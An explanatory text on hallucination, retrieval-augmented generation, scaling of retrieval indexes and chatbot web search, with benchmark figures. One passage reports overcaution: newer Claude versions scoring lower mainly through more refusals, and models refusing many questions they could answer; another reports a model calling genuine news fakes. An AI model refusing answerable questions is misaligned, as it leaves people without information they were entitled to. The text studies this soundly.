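Some errors would remain even if a model remembered everything it had read. Suppose a body of text states people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses that share, 20%, to estimate the probability that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone new. The probability of seeing something that hasn't yet appeared is called the missing mass.

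*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) applies this to questions and calls the share of facts that appear exactly once the singleton rate. A model with perfect memory could give the correct birthday for all 200 people in the example. But about 20% of new questions from the same source would concern people the text never mentions, and since birthdays follow no pattern, the model's guesses for them would almost always be wrong. A model that always answers will therefore get about 20% of the new questions wrong, however many parameters it has. Einstein's birthday does not add to these errors, because the text gives it so often.

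Kalai and Vempala had made a related argument about generated text in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies in real text. Real text regularly includes facts that were not in the training text, so a calibrated model must give some probability to statements that were not in it either. The training text does not show which of these statements are true, and far more of them are false. Most of that probability therefore goes to false statements, and the model will produce them at a rate roughly equal to the missing mass.

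*Innovation* (2026) examines the strong assumptions behind this result. One is that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This often fails for real facts, since a model can infer some unseen facts from others. The possible error in the bound also grows with the size of the training text, so for a large enough text the bound guarantees nothing without a further assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen statements.

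The statistical argument also leaves out forgetting. The museum's founding year appears on three pages, so it is neither unseen nor a singleton, and a model with perfect memory would get it right. A model with lossy memory can forget the year, and such errors add to the ones the argument predicts.

The main reply is that a model can avoid false statements, whatever the singleton rate, by saying "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer. Such a model is no longer calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it produces new facts less often than real text does, but few users would mind. Kalai and colleagues accept this reply and argue that models keep guessing largely because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score.

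Li's test uses this kind of scoring. Claude Opus scored 73.5% in version 4.6, 67.6% in version 4.7 and 61.9% in version 4.8. Li attributes the decline mainly to more frequent refusals to answer rather than to lost knowledge. When the scoring deducts points for wrong answers, the order of the versions largely reverses.

A model can keep its accuracy steady by saying less about unfamiliar subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures three models' recall (the share of known facts that a model stated) and precision (the share of its statements that were correct) on 600 entities from Wikidata.

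| Model | Recall, least popular entities | Recall, most popular entities | Precision, least popular entities | Precision, most popular entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 39% | 76% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 36% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 8% | 51% | 54% |

GPT-5.4 stated fewer of the facts about obscure entities than about popular ones, but its statements about them were almost as reliable. DeepSeek V3.2 also stated fewer of the facts about obscure entities, and its statements about them were less reliable. Llama 4 Scout stated few of the facts about any entity and was still wrong almost half the time, so low recall does not guarantee accuracy.

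To abstain well, a model must distinguish the facts it can recall from those it can't. Being too cautious is also a problem. Li estimates that a model can refuse tens of percentage points of questions that it could have answered. Even a justified refusal leaves the person asking about the museum without a date.

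## Retrieval from a stored index: how it works and what it recovers

A model that cannot recall a museum's founding year can still copy it from a page in its input. When that page comes from a stored index, anyone who can edit the index can change the answer.

### From question to answer

The name RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), and later systems follow much the same steps.

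Preparation starts with splitting the documents. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Short passages take up little of the context window and let the search pick out the few sentences that matter. But splitting can separate a fact from its subject. If the museum's page names it only in the opening paragraph and says "It opened to the public in 1926" further down, the passage with the year may never name the museum. Some systems let neighbouring passages overlap to make this less common.

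The older way to make the passages searchable is to match words. The index lists the passages that contain each word, and a formula such as BM25 scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, so the museum's name affects the score far more than "when" or "was".

The newer method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text, and training makes the vectors of related texts similar. Lewis and colleagues used one network for passages and another for questions, both versions of BERT, an early Google language model. They computed the 21 million passage vectors once and stored them. When a question arrives, the retriever computes its vector and scores passages by the dot product. To calculate the dot product of two vectors, it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds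 up the results. With vectors of only two numbers, a question at (1, 2) and a passage at (2, 1) have a dot product of 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

Embeddings can match a question that contains "founded" to a passage that contains only "opened". On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 44.0% correctly with embeddings and 31.8% with BM25. But BM25 did slightly better at checking claims about named people and places, where an exact match on the name helps most. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that on PopQA, the test of obscure subjects, embeddings did better overall but BM25 did better on the least popular subjects. For questions about a small museum with an unusual name, BM25 may be the safer choice.

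The retriever keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, often between three and ten. Computing 21 million dot products for every question would be slow, so the software usually runs an approximate search, which examines only the parts of the index most likely to contain good matches and occasionally misses a good passage. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each top passage and puts the passages in a better order. A program then writes the chosen passages and the question into the language model's input, and the language model answers.

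### Weighing several passages

The top passages may miss the point or contradict each other. Lewis and colleagues had the language model consider each passage separately and then averaged the results, giving more weight to passages with higher scores. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and passages *z*,

*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *p*(*z*|*x*) · *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over the top *k* passages. The weight *p*(*z*|*x*) is proportional to the exponential of the passage's dot product with the question, scaled so that the *k* weights add up to 1. The other factor, *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*), is the probability that the model gives to the answer when it reads the question together with that passage.

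Suppose retrieval returns three passages for the museum question. The first, from the museum's own page, gives the year. The second, from a town guide, mentions the museum without a date. The third is about a different museum, founded in 1931. Without any useful passage, the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.3 and 1926 only 0.125, as in the earlier example.

| Passage | Dot product | Weight | Probability of 1926 | Probability of 1931 |
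|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum's own page | 4 | 0.665 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Town guide | 3 | 0.245 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| Page about another museum | 2 | 0.090 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.63 | 0.16 |

The right year wins because the best passage also has the highest score. If we swapped the scores of the museum's own page and the page about the other museum, 1931 would win by 0.61 to 0.14.

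Many systems now skip the sum and put all the passages into one input, leaving the model to combine the information in them. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, call this the dominant approach. It needs no special training and works even with a commercial model whose weights are not public.

Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 44.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, using a language model with 400 million parameters. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters that retrieved no documents, correctly answered 34.5%. The smaller model's own knowledge also contributed, since the system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. When it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway in another test, one passage strongly influenced the start of the title *The Sun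 Also Rises*, but none stood out for the rest, because the model's weights were enough to complete it.

### REALM, RETRO and Atlas

A few months before Lewis and colleagues, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, had used the same sum over passages and made retrieval part of pretraining. Their program hid words in a sentence, the retriever fetched passages, and the language model filled the gaps. Nobody had to label which passages were relevant. Each training step instead pushed a passage's score up or down by an amount proportional to

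*r*(*z*) = [*p*(*y*|*x*, *z*) / *p*(*y*|*x*) − 1] · *p*(*z*|*x*)

A passage's score therefore rises if the right answer is more probable with that passage than in the weighted average. If REALM were trained on the museum question, *r* would be +0.28 for the museum's own page, −0.20 for the town guide and −0.08 for the page about the other museum. Over many examples, the retriever learns to give higher scores to passages that contain answers.

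During this kind of training, every change to the network that embeds passages makes the stored vectors slightly out of date, so Guu and colleagues recomputed the whole index every few hundred steps. Lewis and colleagues avoided recomputing it by keeping the passage vectors fixed and training only the language model and the network that embeds questions.

RETRO, from 2022, changed the language model itself by adding layers to process passages retrieved from an index of 1.75 trillion tokens, hundreds of times the size of Wikipedia. It could match the perplexity of much larger models. But Shao and colleagues point out that RETRO's designers used this index only to measure perplexity and tested question answering with a small Wikipedia index.

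*Atlas* (2022) applied retrieval to learning new tasks from a few examples. It pairs Contriever, an embedding retriever, with a language model that processes each passage separately and combines the passages as it writes the answer. *Atlas* also tested what happens when the index changes, which is the test most relevant here.

### Updating answers by replacing documents

When Alder Rail appoints a new chief executive, the operator of an index can embed the passages from the company's new page and replace the old ones with them. The model's next answer can then be correct without further training.

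Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 government posts whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same system who held each post, once with a Wikipedia index from each date.

| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The system mostly answered from whichever version of Wikipedia it had, and the newer index updated its answers with almost no loss of accuracy. Even with the matching index, it got about three in ten of these simple questions wrong.

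*Atlas* reports a harder version. The researchers trained the model on questions with their 2017 answers, using a 2017 Wikipedia index, so both the weights and the documents reflected the old facts. They then replaced the index with one from 2020, without further training. Accuracy on the 2020 answers rose to about 53%, close to the model's score on the 2017 answers with the 2017 index. T5, trained on the same 2017 answers but without an index, could not be updated in a comparable way.

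In both tests, a complete new encyclopedia replaced the old one. Many organisations instead add new pages and keep the old ones, which gives the model conflicting documents. The retriever may not help sort them by age. *It's About Time* (2024) notes that Atlas ignores the time a question refers to when it ranks passages.

### Looking up the next token

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, applied retrieval to single tokens. Their method, kNN-LM, runs a trained model once over a body of text and stores an entry for every position. Each entry consists of a vector that represents the text so far and the token that came next. When the model later has to predict a token, the program finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one (1,024 of them in the experiments) and looks at which tokens followed. Nearer entries count for more, which gives a second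 set of probabilities, *p*_kNN. The program mixes these with the model's own probabilities, *p*_LM:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = λ *p*_kNN(*y*|*x*) + (1 − λ) *p*_LM(*y*|*x*)

One test passage, about a New Zealand rugby team of the 1880s, breaks off after "Having made a significant impact on the". The next word is "development", to which the model alone gave a probability of 0.124. The nearest stored entry came from a sentence about the team's captain that continued with the same word, and *p*_kNN was 0.998. With λ at 0.25, the best value for this dataset, the result is

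0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.34

Encoding the word now takes about 1.5 bits instead of about 3. Bad neighbours do limited harm because, even if *p*_kNN is zero for the right word, the mixture keeps three quarters of the model's own probability, so encoding the word takes only about 0.4 bits more than with the model alone.

The stored text in this experiment was the model's own training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Retrieving entries from it lowered perplexity on new articles from 18.65 to 16.12. The gain came mostly from rare patterns, such as names and facts, that appeared in the training text but that the model could not reproduce from its weights alone.

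Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether a model could get the same benefit by memorising its training text in its weights. They trained a model without dropout, which discourages memorisation by switching off random parts of the network during training. The model learned to predict every token of its training text, so it had enough capacity to memorise it. But its perplexity on other articles was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the ordinary model. Combining the two models lowered the ordinary model's perplexity by only 0.1, while adding the stored entries lowered it by 1.9. Memorising the text in the weights had made the network worse at identifying when an old passage was relevant to a new one.

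That network had 247 million parameters, more than two for every token of its training text. Large models have far fewer parameters per token.

In a further experiment, storing text in an index was more effective than training on it for predicting rare strings. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and given an index of 3 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 13.73, while the same design trained on all 3 billion tokens without an index reached 15.17.

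### How much an index adds to training

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses of text. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens from DCLM, an open collection of web text. For each model, they built indexes of increasing size from the same collection, each containing all the smaller ones. The retriever added the five best passages to the model's input. They evaluated the models on nine tests of science, common sense and general knowledge, mainly by measuring the perplexity of the correct answer.

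Singh and colleagues fitted the results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the size of the model and the amount of data. Let *n* be the number of parameters, *d* the number of training tokens and *r* the number of tokens in the index, all in billions. Without an index, the predicted perplexity is

*P* = *A* *n*^(−α) + *B* *d*^(−β) + *L*₀

so it falls as the model or its training text grows, towards a floor of *L*₀. An index lowers it further, to

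*L* = *P* − *C* · *n*^(−δ) · *s*^(−ζ) · ln(1 + η*r*)

where *s* is the number of training tokens per parameter divided by 10. The other letters are constants, which Singh and colleagues fitted separately for each test.

The exponents δ and ζ determine how much the benefit of an index depends on a model's size and training. If both were zero, an index would lower perplexity by the same amount for every model. On Natural Questions, δ was 0.604 and ζ was 0.258. A model one tenth the size, with the same index and the same training per parameter, therefore gains about four times as much (10^0.604 ≈ 4). Training a model on ten times as much text divides its gain by about 1.8. Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine tests, all except CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which test common sense and multi-step reasoning.

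The formula's predictions for models left out of the fit were off by 6.3% on average. The error was 7.0% with the gain set to be the same for every model, and 9.2% with no term for the index. The formula is much less reliable outside the range of model sizes used to fit it. When fitted only to the larger models, its predictions for the 30-million-parameter model were off by 33% on average.

Most of the benefit came from a small index. Singh and colleagues tested indexes of up to 20 tokens per parameter, but one token per parameter gave the models a median of 91% of the largest gain observed. A model with 1 billion parameters therefore got most of its improvement from an index of 1 billion tokens, about 1% of the text used in its full-length training run.

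The researchers also calculated how much further training would match the gains from retrieval. On Natural Questions, when a model had trained on only about one token per parameter, each token in the index gave the same gain as 0.23 tokens of further training. At about 100 training tokens per parameter, the equivalent was 13.6 tokens. The figure rose because further training had become so unproductive that matching even a modest gain would have taken a great deal of it, not because the index had become more useful in absolute terms.

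### What the weights had failed to keep

In the main experiments, the index held text that the models had not trained on. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiments for the three largest models with an index made only of text from the models' own training data, and 72–92% of the gain remained.

The result is direct evidence of lossy memory, because the models had already been trained on every passage in that index. If the weights had kept all the useful information and the models could recall it when needed, retrieving the passages would have added nothing. Most of the benefit of retrieval in this study therefore came from supplying training data that the models had failed to store or recall.

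The experiment cannot separate facts that the weights never stored from facts that they stored but the model could not recall, the distinction that Calderon and colleagues drew. Not all of the gain came from supplying missing facts, either. Singh and colleagues read some of the retrieved passages and found that they often matched the topic of a question without containing the answer. Such a passage can still make the correct answer more probable by suggesting words that suit the period or field. In other cases, the documents clearly corrected a factual error. When asked when the first Australian prime minister was elected, a model answered 1977 without documents and 1901 with them.

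The figure also doesn't measure how well retrieval remedies outdated knowledge, because the "new" text came from the same collection as the training text and covered much the same facts and years. It helped slightly more than the reused text, mainly when a model had trained on little data. An index of news from after the knowledge cutoff would contain facts absent from the training text, which reused text could not supply.

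In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in larger models, measured by accuracy. They trained models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters on open datasets, then used the same datasets as an index. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics, retrieval raised the smallest model's score from 48.7% to 60.6%. When the index held exactly the text that model had trained on, the score was 58.6%, so reused text gave about 83% of the gain. Most of the improvement remained after the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the exam questions.

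They also calculated that, without an index, the models would have needed 4.9 times as much training computation on average to reach the same MMLU score, but the largest model would have needed only 2.9 times as much. Retrieval helped larger models less because they had already learned more of the text during training.

### Why perplexity and accuracy disagree

In Singh and colleagues' study, retrieval improved perplexity most for small models but improved accuracy most for large ones. The researchers could fit the formula to error rates on six multiple-choice tests, and both exponents were negative on all six, meaning that retrieval corrected more answers for models that were larger or had trained for longer.

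Perplexity here depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy depends on whether that probability is higher than those of the other choices. A made-up example with one-token answers shows how the two measures can diverge.

| | Correct answer, before → after | Best wrong answer, before → after | Perplexity of correct answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.10 | 100 → 25 | Wrong → wrong |
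| Large model | 0.30 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 3.3 → 2.8 | Wrong → right |

The passage indicates the kind of answer required, which raises the small model's probabilities for both the right answer and the competing ones. Its perplexity drops by three quarters, but it still chooses the same answer. The large model's perplexity has little room to improve, and a slight shift in probabilities is enough to correct its answer.

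Data from Singh and colleagues support this account. The researchers also fitted the formula to the Brier score, which compares the probabilities of all the choices without picking one as the answer. On five of the six tests, the Brier score gave the same pattern as accuracy, so the reversal appears as soon as the measure includes the wrong answers. It is less certain why larger models are better at separating the right answer from the wrong ones, but they can probably make better use of what a passage says.

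In a related result, Shao and colleagues found that retrieval helped Pythia, a family of weak open models, with simple recall but not with reasoning. On questions that require only finding a fact in a passage, Pythia benefited about as much as the better-trained OLMo models. On MMLU and a medical exam, OLMo improved with retrieval, but Pythia stayed near random guessing with or without documents, even at 12 billion parameters.

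Accuracy gains from retrieval do not keep growing with model size. In Fang and colleagues' larger models, the gain on MMLU shrank from 11.9 percentage points at 6.4 billion parameters to 5.5 at 77.8 billion. The two studies used different tests and training text, but together they suggest that retrieval improves accuracy most in models that are capable enough to use a retrieved passage but still lack much of the information in it.

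The accuracy results also leave out the tests closest to the museum question, Natural Questions and SimpleQA (OpenAI's set of short factual questions). Singh and colleagues' models gave so few exactly right answers on these tests that the error rate barely changed. For pure factual recall, the study shows only that retrieval lowers perplexity.

### The size and contents of the index

Shao and colleagues built a much larger index, MassiveDS, with 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other text. They tested it with several models, including Llama 2 7B, and compared it with smaller indexes that each drew on a single source.

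| Test (Llama 2 7B, % correct) | No index | Wikipedia only | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exam) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

On the two sets of factual questions, accuracy kept rising as the researchers enlarged the index from a small sample of MassiveDS to the whole. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, the 7-billion-parameter model already beat the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval on both sets.

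This is compatible with the finding that one index token per parameter gives 91% of the benefit, even though MassiveDS has about 200 per parameter, because the measures differ. A modest sample of the web contains enough on almost any topic to lower the perplexity of an answer, but to state a rare fact, the model needs one of the few pages that contain it. If the museum's three pages were scattered through 15 trillion tokens of web text, a random sample of 20 billion tokens, the size of Singh and colleagues' largest index, would have about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. An organisation that wants its model to answer questions about obscure subjects therefore has good reason to index everything it can.

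Choosing the right source can matter as much as the size of the index. On Natural Questions, Wikipedia alone did as well as an index hundreds of times larger, because the reference answers were taken from Wikipedia. Adding irrelevant text did little harm in either study. Shao and colleagues' retriever drew more on scientific papers for medical questions and more on Wikipedia and web pages for general ones, and Fang and colleagues added large amounts of web text to their Wikipedia index with hardly any loss on SimpleQA.

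The form of the indexed text also affects accuracy. Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA with several indexes. Without documents, the model scored 1.5%.

| Index | Correct on SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Wikimedia's ready-made Wikipedia text, November 2023 | 55.4% |
| Text from the Online Language Modelling project's software, June 2025 | 59.1% |
| The researchers' own extraction of Wikipedia, June 2025 | 69.0% |
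| The same, plus their other datasets | 73.7% |
| The same extraction, plus the non-Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA cites | 85.2% |

The ready-made versions often dropped tables, bullet points and the summary boxes beside articles. A museum's founding year is often in one of these boxes, so an index can lack the year even though the article gives it. The last row is idealised, since someone building a real index wouldn't know which pages the questions came from. Only a small fraction of those pages were in Common Crawl, the public web crawl behind most open datasets. A larger index from the same crawl would still have lacked most of them, though a search engine might have found some.

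### When retrieval finds the wrong passage

Retrieval helps models answer questions about obscure subjects, but how much it helps depends on the search. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports tests on PopQA in which models received the top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph for each question. When Contriever chose the paragraph, GPT-3's accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points, to 41%. GPT-Neo, an open model with only 2.7 billion parameters, did better with retrieval than GPT-3 did without it, both overall and on the 4,000 least popular subjects.

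The modest overall gain for GPT-3 hides larger changes in both directions.

| GPT-3's answers | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Corrected by retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Spoiled by retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong with and without retrieval | 49% | 11% |

These figures imply that GPT-3 was right about 84% of the time when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer and about 10% of the time when it did not. With no paragraph, it would have answered about 22% of those latter questions correctly, so a paragraph without the answer made it less accurate. The retriever found a paragraph with the answer for only 42% of all the questions, and most of the remaining errors were due to failed searches.

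Retrieval did harm mainly on questions about popular subjects, where GPT-3 often had the right answer in its weights. The researchers therefore tried retrieving only when a subject's Wikipedia page had fewer views than a threshold they chose for each type of question. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 percentage points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. It used Contriever to retrieve text for unpopular subjects and had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph before answering questions about popular ones. Smaller models gained little from this selectivity because their weights were rarely more reliable than the retrieved text.

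GPT-3 is old, and one paragraph is little text by current standards, but later work also points to search as a bottleneck. Shao and colleagues retrieved 500 passages per question and used a reranker to choose the best three, which improved accuracy on trivia and Natural Questions. They then replaced the reranker with a program that was given the correct answer and searched the passages for it. Accuracy rose well above what the real reranker had achieved, so the 500 passages already included useful ones that the reranker had not chosen. Singh and colleagues ran a similar check by adding the correct answer to the search query. This helped on factual questions but made almost no difference on school mathematics problems, which already contain the information needed to solve them.

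## Live web search and how much it raises accuracy

The owner of a stored index has to find and add every page a model might need. Search engines already do this for a large part of the web, and their crawlers often find a new page on a major news site within minutes. A chatbot that can query a search engine may therefore find both the announcement about Alder Rail and one of the museum's three pages, even though nobody prepared for either question.

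### The search loop

The RAG systems described so far usually search once, before the model starts to write, and use the question as the query. In live web search, the model controls the search. Its developers put a description of a search tool and the format for requests in the context window. When a user asks in October who runs Alder Rail and where that person worked before, the model can answer immediately or write a search request such as "Alder Rail chief executive 2026".

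If the model writes a search request, the surrounding software pauses it, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the context window. The results are usually page titles, addresses and short extracts, and the model can then request the full text of a page. Suppose the first results give the new chief executive's name but not her last job. The model can write a second query that includes her name, which it could not have done at the start. Once it has both facts, it writes the answer and links to the pages it used.

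A model using web search is still doing ordinary next-token prediction at every step. It writes the search request as text, then continues from the results, which are also text. Its weights therefore still determine whether it searches, what it searches for and when it stops.

### From WebGPT to Search-R1

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, open links, scroll, find phrases on a page and save quotations. It then wrote an answer from the saved quotations, with references. It first learned to imitate about 6,000 browsing sessions by people. The researchers then trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used it to pick the best of 64 attempts at each answer. People preferred the resulting answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Preference is an imperfect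 measure of accuracy, since a well-chosen quotation can make a wrong answer look convincing.

Lazaridou and colleagues, who had measured how models go out of date, tried a simpler method without further training in *Internet-Augmented Language Models* (2022). Their program sent each question to Google, split the top 20 pages into short paragraphs and put the best-matching ones into the model's input, along with a few worked examples. The model wrote an answer from each paragraph, and the program used the model's probabilities to choose one answer. Models with search did better than models of the same size without it, and sometimes better than larger ones. But the method searched only once per question, in the user's own words, so it could not have handled the question about the chief executive's last job.

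Search-R1 (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) learned to search by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts and adjusts the model's weights to make the choices behind them more likely. The model reasons in writing and can send search queries as it goes, receiving three passages for each, until it gives an answer. It earns a reward only if that answer matches the correct one, and it sees no examples of when to search or what to type. The program skips the retrieved passages when it adjusts the weights so that the model doesn't learn to predict search results, which it never has to write.

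With this training, a model with 7 billion parameters answered about 43% of questions correctly across seven tests, compared with about 30% using ordinary one-step retrieval. The researchers used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web, so the result shows better searching but does not measure how well the model keeps up with events. The reward also gives no credit for an accurate citation or for admitting that a search failed, so it encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue most tests do.

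OpenAI used the same general approach for deep research, a 2025 product that can spend many minutes on one question. The company trained the underlying model by reinforcement learning on tasks that required browsing.

### Why a model may not search

A language model has no clock, and in its training text the present is the last months before the cutoff. Unless the context window includes the date, the model will most likely give one from its training text, often well before the cutoff because that text includes so little about the final months.

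A wrong date can make a search look unnecessary. If a fact has a 1% chance of changing each month, there is a 15% chance that it has changed within 16 months of the cutoff, which is a good reason to look up who runs Alder Rail. If the model treats the cutoff as today's date, the name in its weights appears to be current. Models do not normally calculate such probabilities, but they can be trained to search for facts of this kind, and the current date lets them estimate how much could have changed.

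The same mistake can lead a model to deny a recent event. A model has no information about an earthquake that happened after its cutoff. If it treats its cutoff date as today's date, the lack of any report suggests that a user who mentions the earthquake is wrong, but that lack is not evidence against the user if a year has passed since the cutoff.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described such a case in November 2025. He had early access to Gemini 3 but had forgotten to switch on its search tool. The model kept saying that the year was 2024 and called the news articles and images he showed it fakes. Once he switched on search, it accepted the date.

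Chat products usually supply the current date in a system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the conversation. Some of these prompts also describe the model's knowledge. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, compare two that developers have published. Grok's prompt describes the model's knowledge as "continuously updated" with no strict cutoff, although Grok 4's weights have a cutoff of November 2024. Claude's prompt gives a cutoff date and instructs the model to point out that its answer may be outdated and to direct the user to web search. The researchers do not claim that these differences explain how the two chatbots perform, since the chatbots also differ in their search systems and training.

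### RealTime QA and FreshQA

Two early tests showed that search helps models answer questions about current facts. RealTime QA, which Kasai and colleagues launched in 2022, took new multiple-choice questions each week from news organisations' quizzes. According to Suzgun and colleagues, the best systems with retrieval scored roughly 60% at the start and a little over 80% by 2024. When the search returned nothing useful, GPT-3 often gave an outdated answer.

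FreshQA (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) has 600 questions, grouped by whether their answers change quickly, slowly or never, with a further group for questions that contain false premises. Adding search results to the model's input in date order, with the newest last, raised GPT-4's accuracy from under a third to about three quarters.

The models in both studies are now obsolete. The later tests below use new questions and complete commercial products.

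### Same-day news

On each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC news services. They had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 questions a day for each service, for a total of 2,100. Each question stated the day's date and asked for a specific detail, such as the number of detainees moved from Syria to Iraq. It had five options, and the wrong ones were plausible near misses.

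Six chatbots answered each question at about the same time, using their own search tools. The chatbots' knowledge cutoffs were all at least a year old.

| Chatbot | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
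| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage on questions it generated, so its lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate. The developers have since released newer models.

To measure the effect of search, the researchers switched it off for the 350 questions from the US and Canada service. The five stronger chatbots scored 51–61% without search and 89–97% with it. Grok 4 gained the most, about 46 percentage points, and GPT-5 the least, about 31.

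### What the five options conceal

Random guessing would score 20%, so 51–61% is far above chance for models that had seen no text about the events. Some questions about new events ask for old facts. For example, one Turkish question, prompted by a mayor's resignation, asked when the mayor's district had separated from its neighbour. In other cases, a model can use background knowledge to rule out options or make an informed guess, as models did with Daily Oracle's questions about events after their cutoffs.

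A standard correction gives a rough idea of how much guessing contributes. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random for the rest, its score is

*score* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/5

With this correction, a score of 51% corresponds to knowing 39% of the answers, and a score of 97% to knowing 96%. Grok 4's gain from search rises from 46 to 57 points, and GPT-5's from 31 to 39. The correction is crude because a model that can eliminate two options has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly without knowing the answer. The corrected estimates of knowledge are therefore still too high, particularly without search.

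The answer options also help chatbots that do search. One question asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, which the BBC article gave as 6,240 per 100,000 people. GPT-5 did not find this figure. It found the number of licences, 357,053, and a 2019 population figure, and calculated about 6.05 licences per 100 people, although those numbers give 6.96. It still answered correctly because it chose the option closest to 6.05.

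On 6 April 2026, the researchers gave the chatbots another day's questions both with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70–71% without them. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the chatbots' ranking stayed the same. Three language models graded the written answers and agreed on about 95% of them. They marked "I could not find" as wrong, so some of the additional errors were failures to find an answer rather than false statements.

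These results suggest that a chatbot with search is right less often than the multiple-choice test indicates, but that search improves accuracy by more. Without search or answer options, a model would have to produce an exact figure from an article it had never seen, and its score would probably fall well below 51%. Even if search then raised the score to only 75% or 80%, the gain could exceed the 31–46 points in the multiple-choice test.

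### The Hindi gap

The average score on Hindi questions was 79.3%, while the averages for the other five services ranged from 88.9% to 91.3%. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish averages were all within about 2.5 points of the English one, so the gap was not a general penalty for languages other than English.

The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led them to English pages. For example, a BBC Hindi article stated that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet.

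Search therefore raised accuracy less on the Hindi questions than on the English ones. GPT-5 gained only 15 points on the Hindi questions, about half its gain on the English ones, although it scored close to 60% on both sets without search.

Topic explains part of the gap, because BBC Hindi publishes more about local incidents, transport and education, which the chatbots handled poorly in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared only articles on the same topic, the gap narrowed but remained. They also sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have widened the gap because a search engine may return more English pages there than it would to a user in India.

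### Why the chatbots were wrong

The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers in the main test. Three language models sorted these into eight categories, mostly by majority vote.

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant or too little | 38.8% |
| The chatbot used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was in the wrong format | 9.2% |
| The chatbot overrode its evidence with its own reasoning or prior knowledge | 8.2% |
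| The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| The chatbot misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The chatbot confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| The chatbot dropped a qualification, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two categories, which both concern finding the right page, account for 71.5% of errors. Misreading the right page was rare. This matches the results for stored indexes, where GPT-3 usually answered correctly when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer. Better models could still reduce errors in finding the right page, because a chatbot writes its own queries and chooses which results to use.

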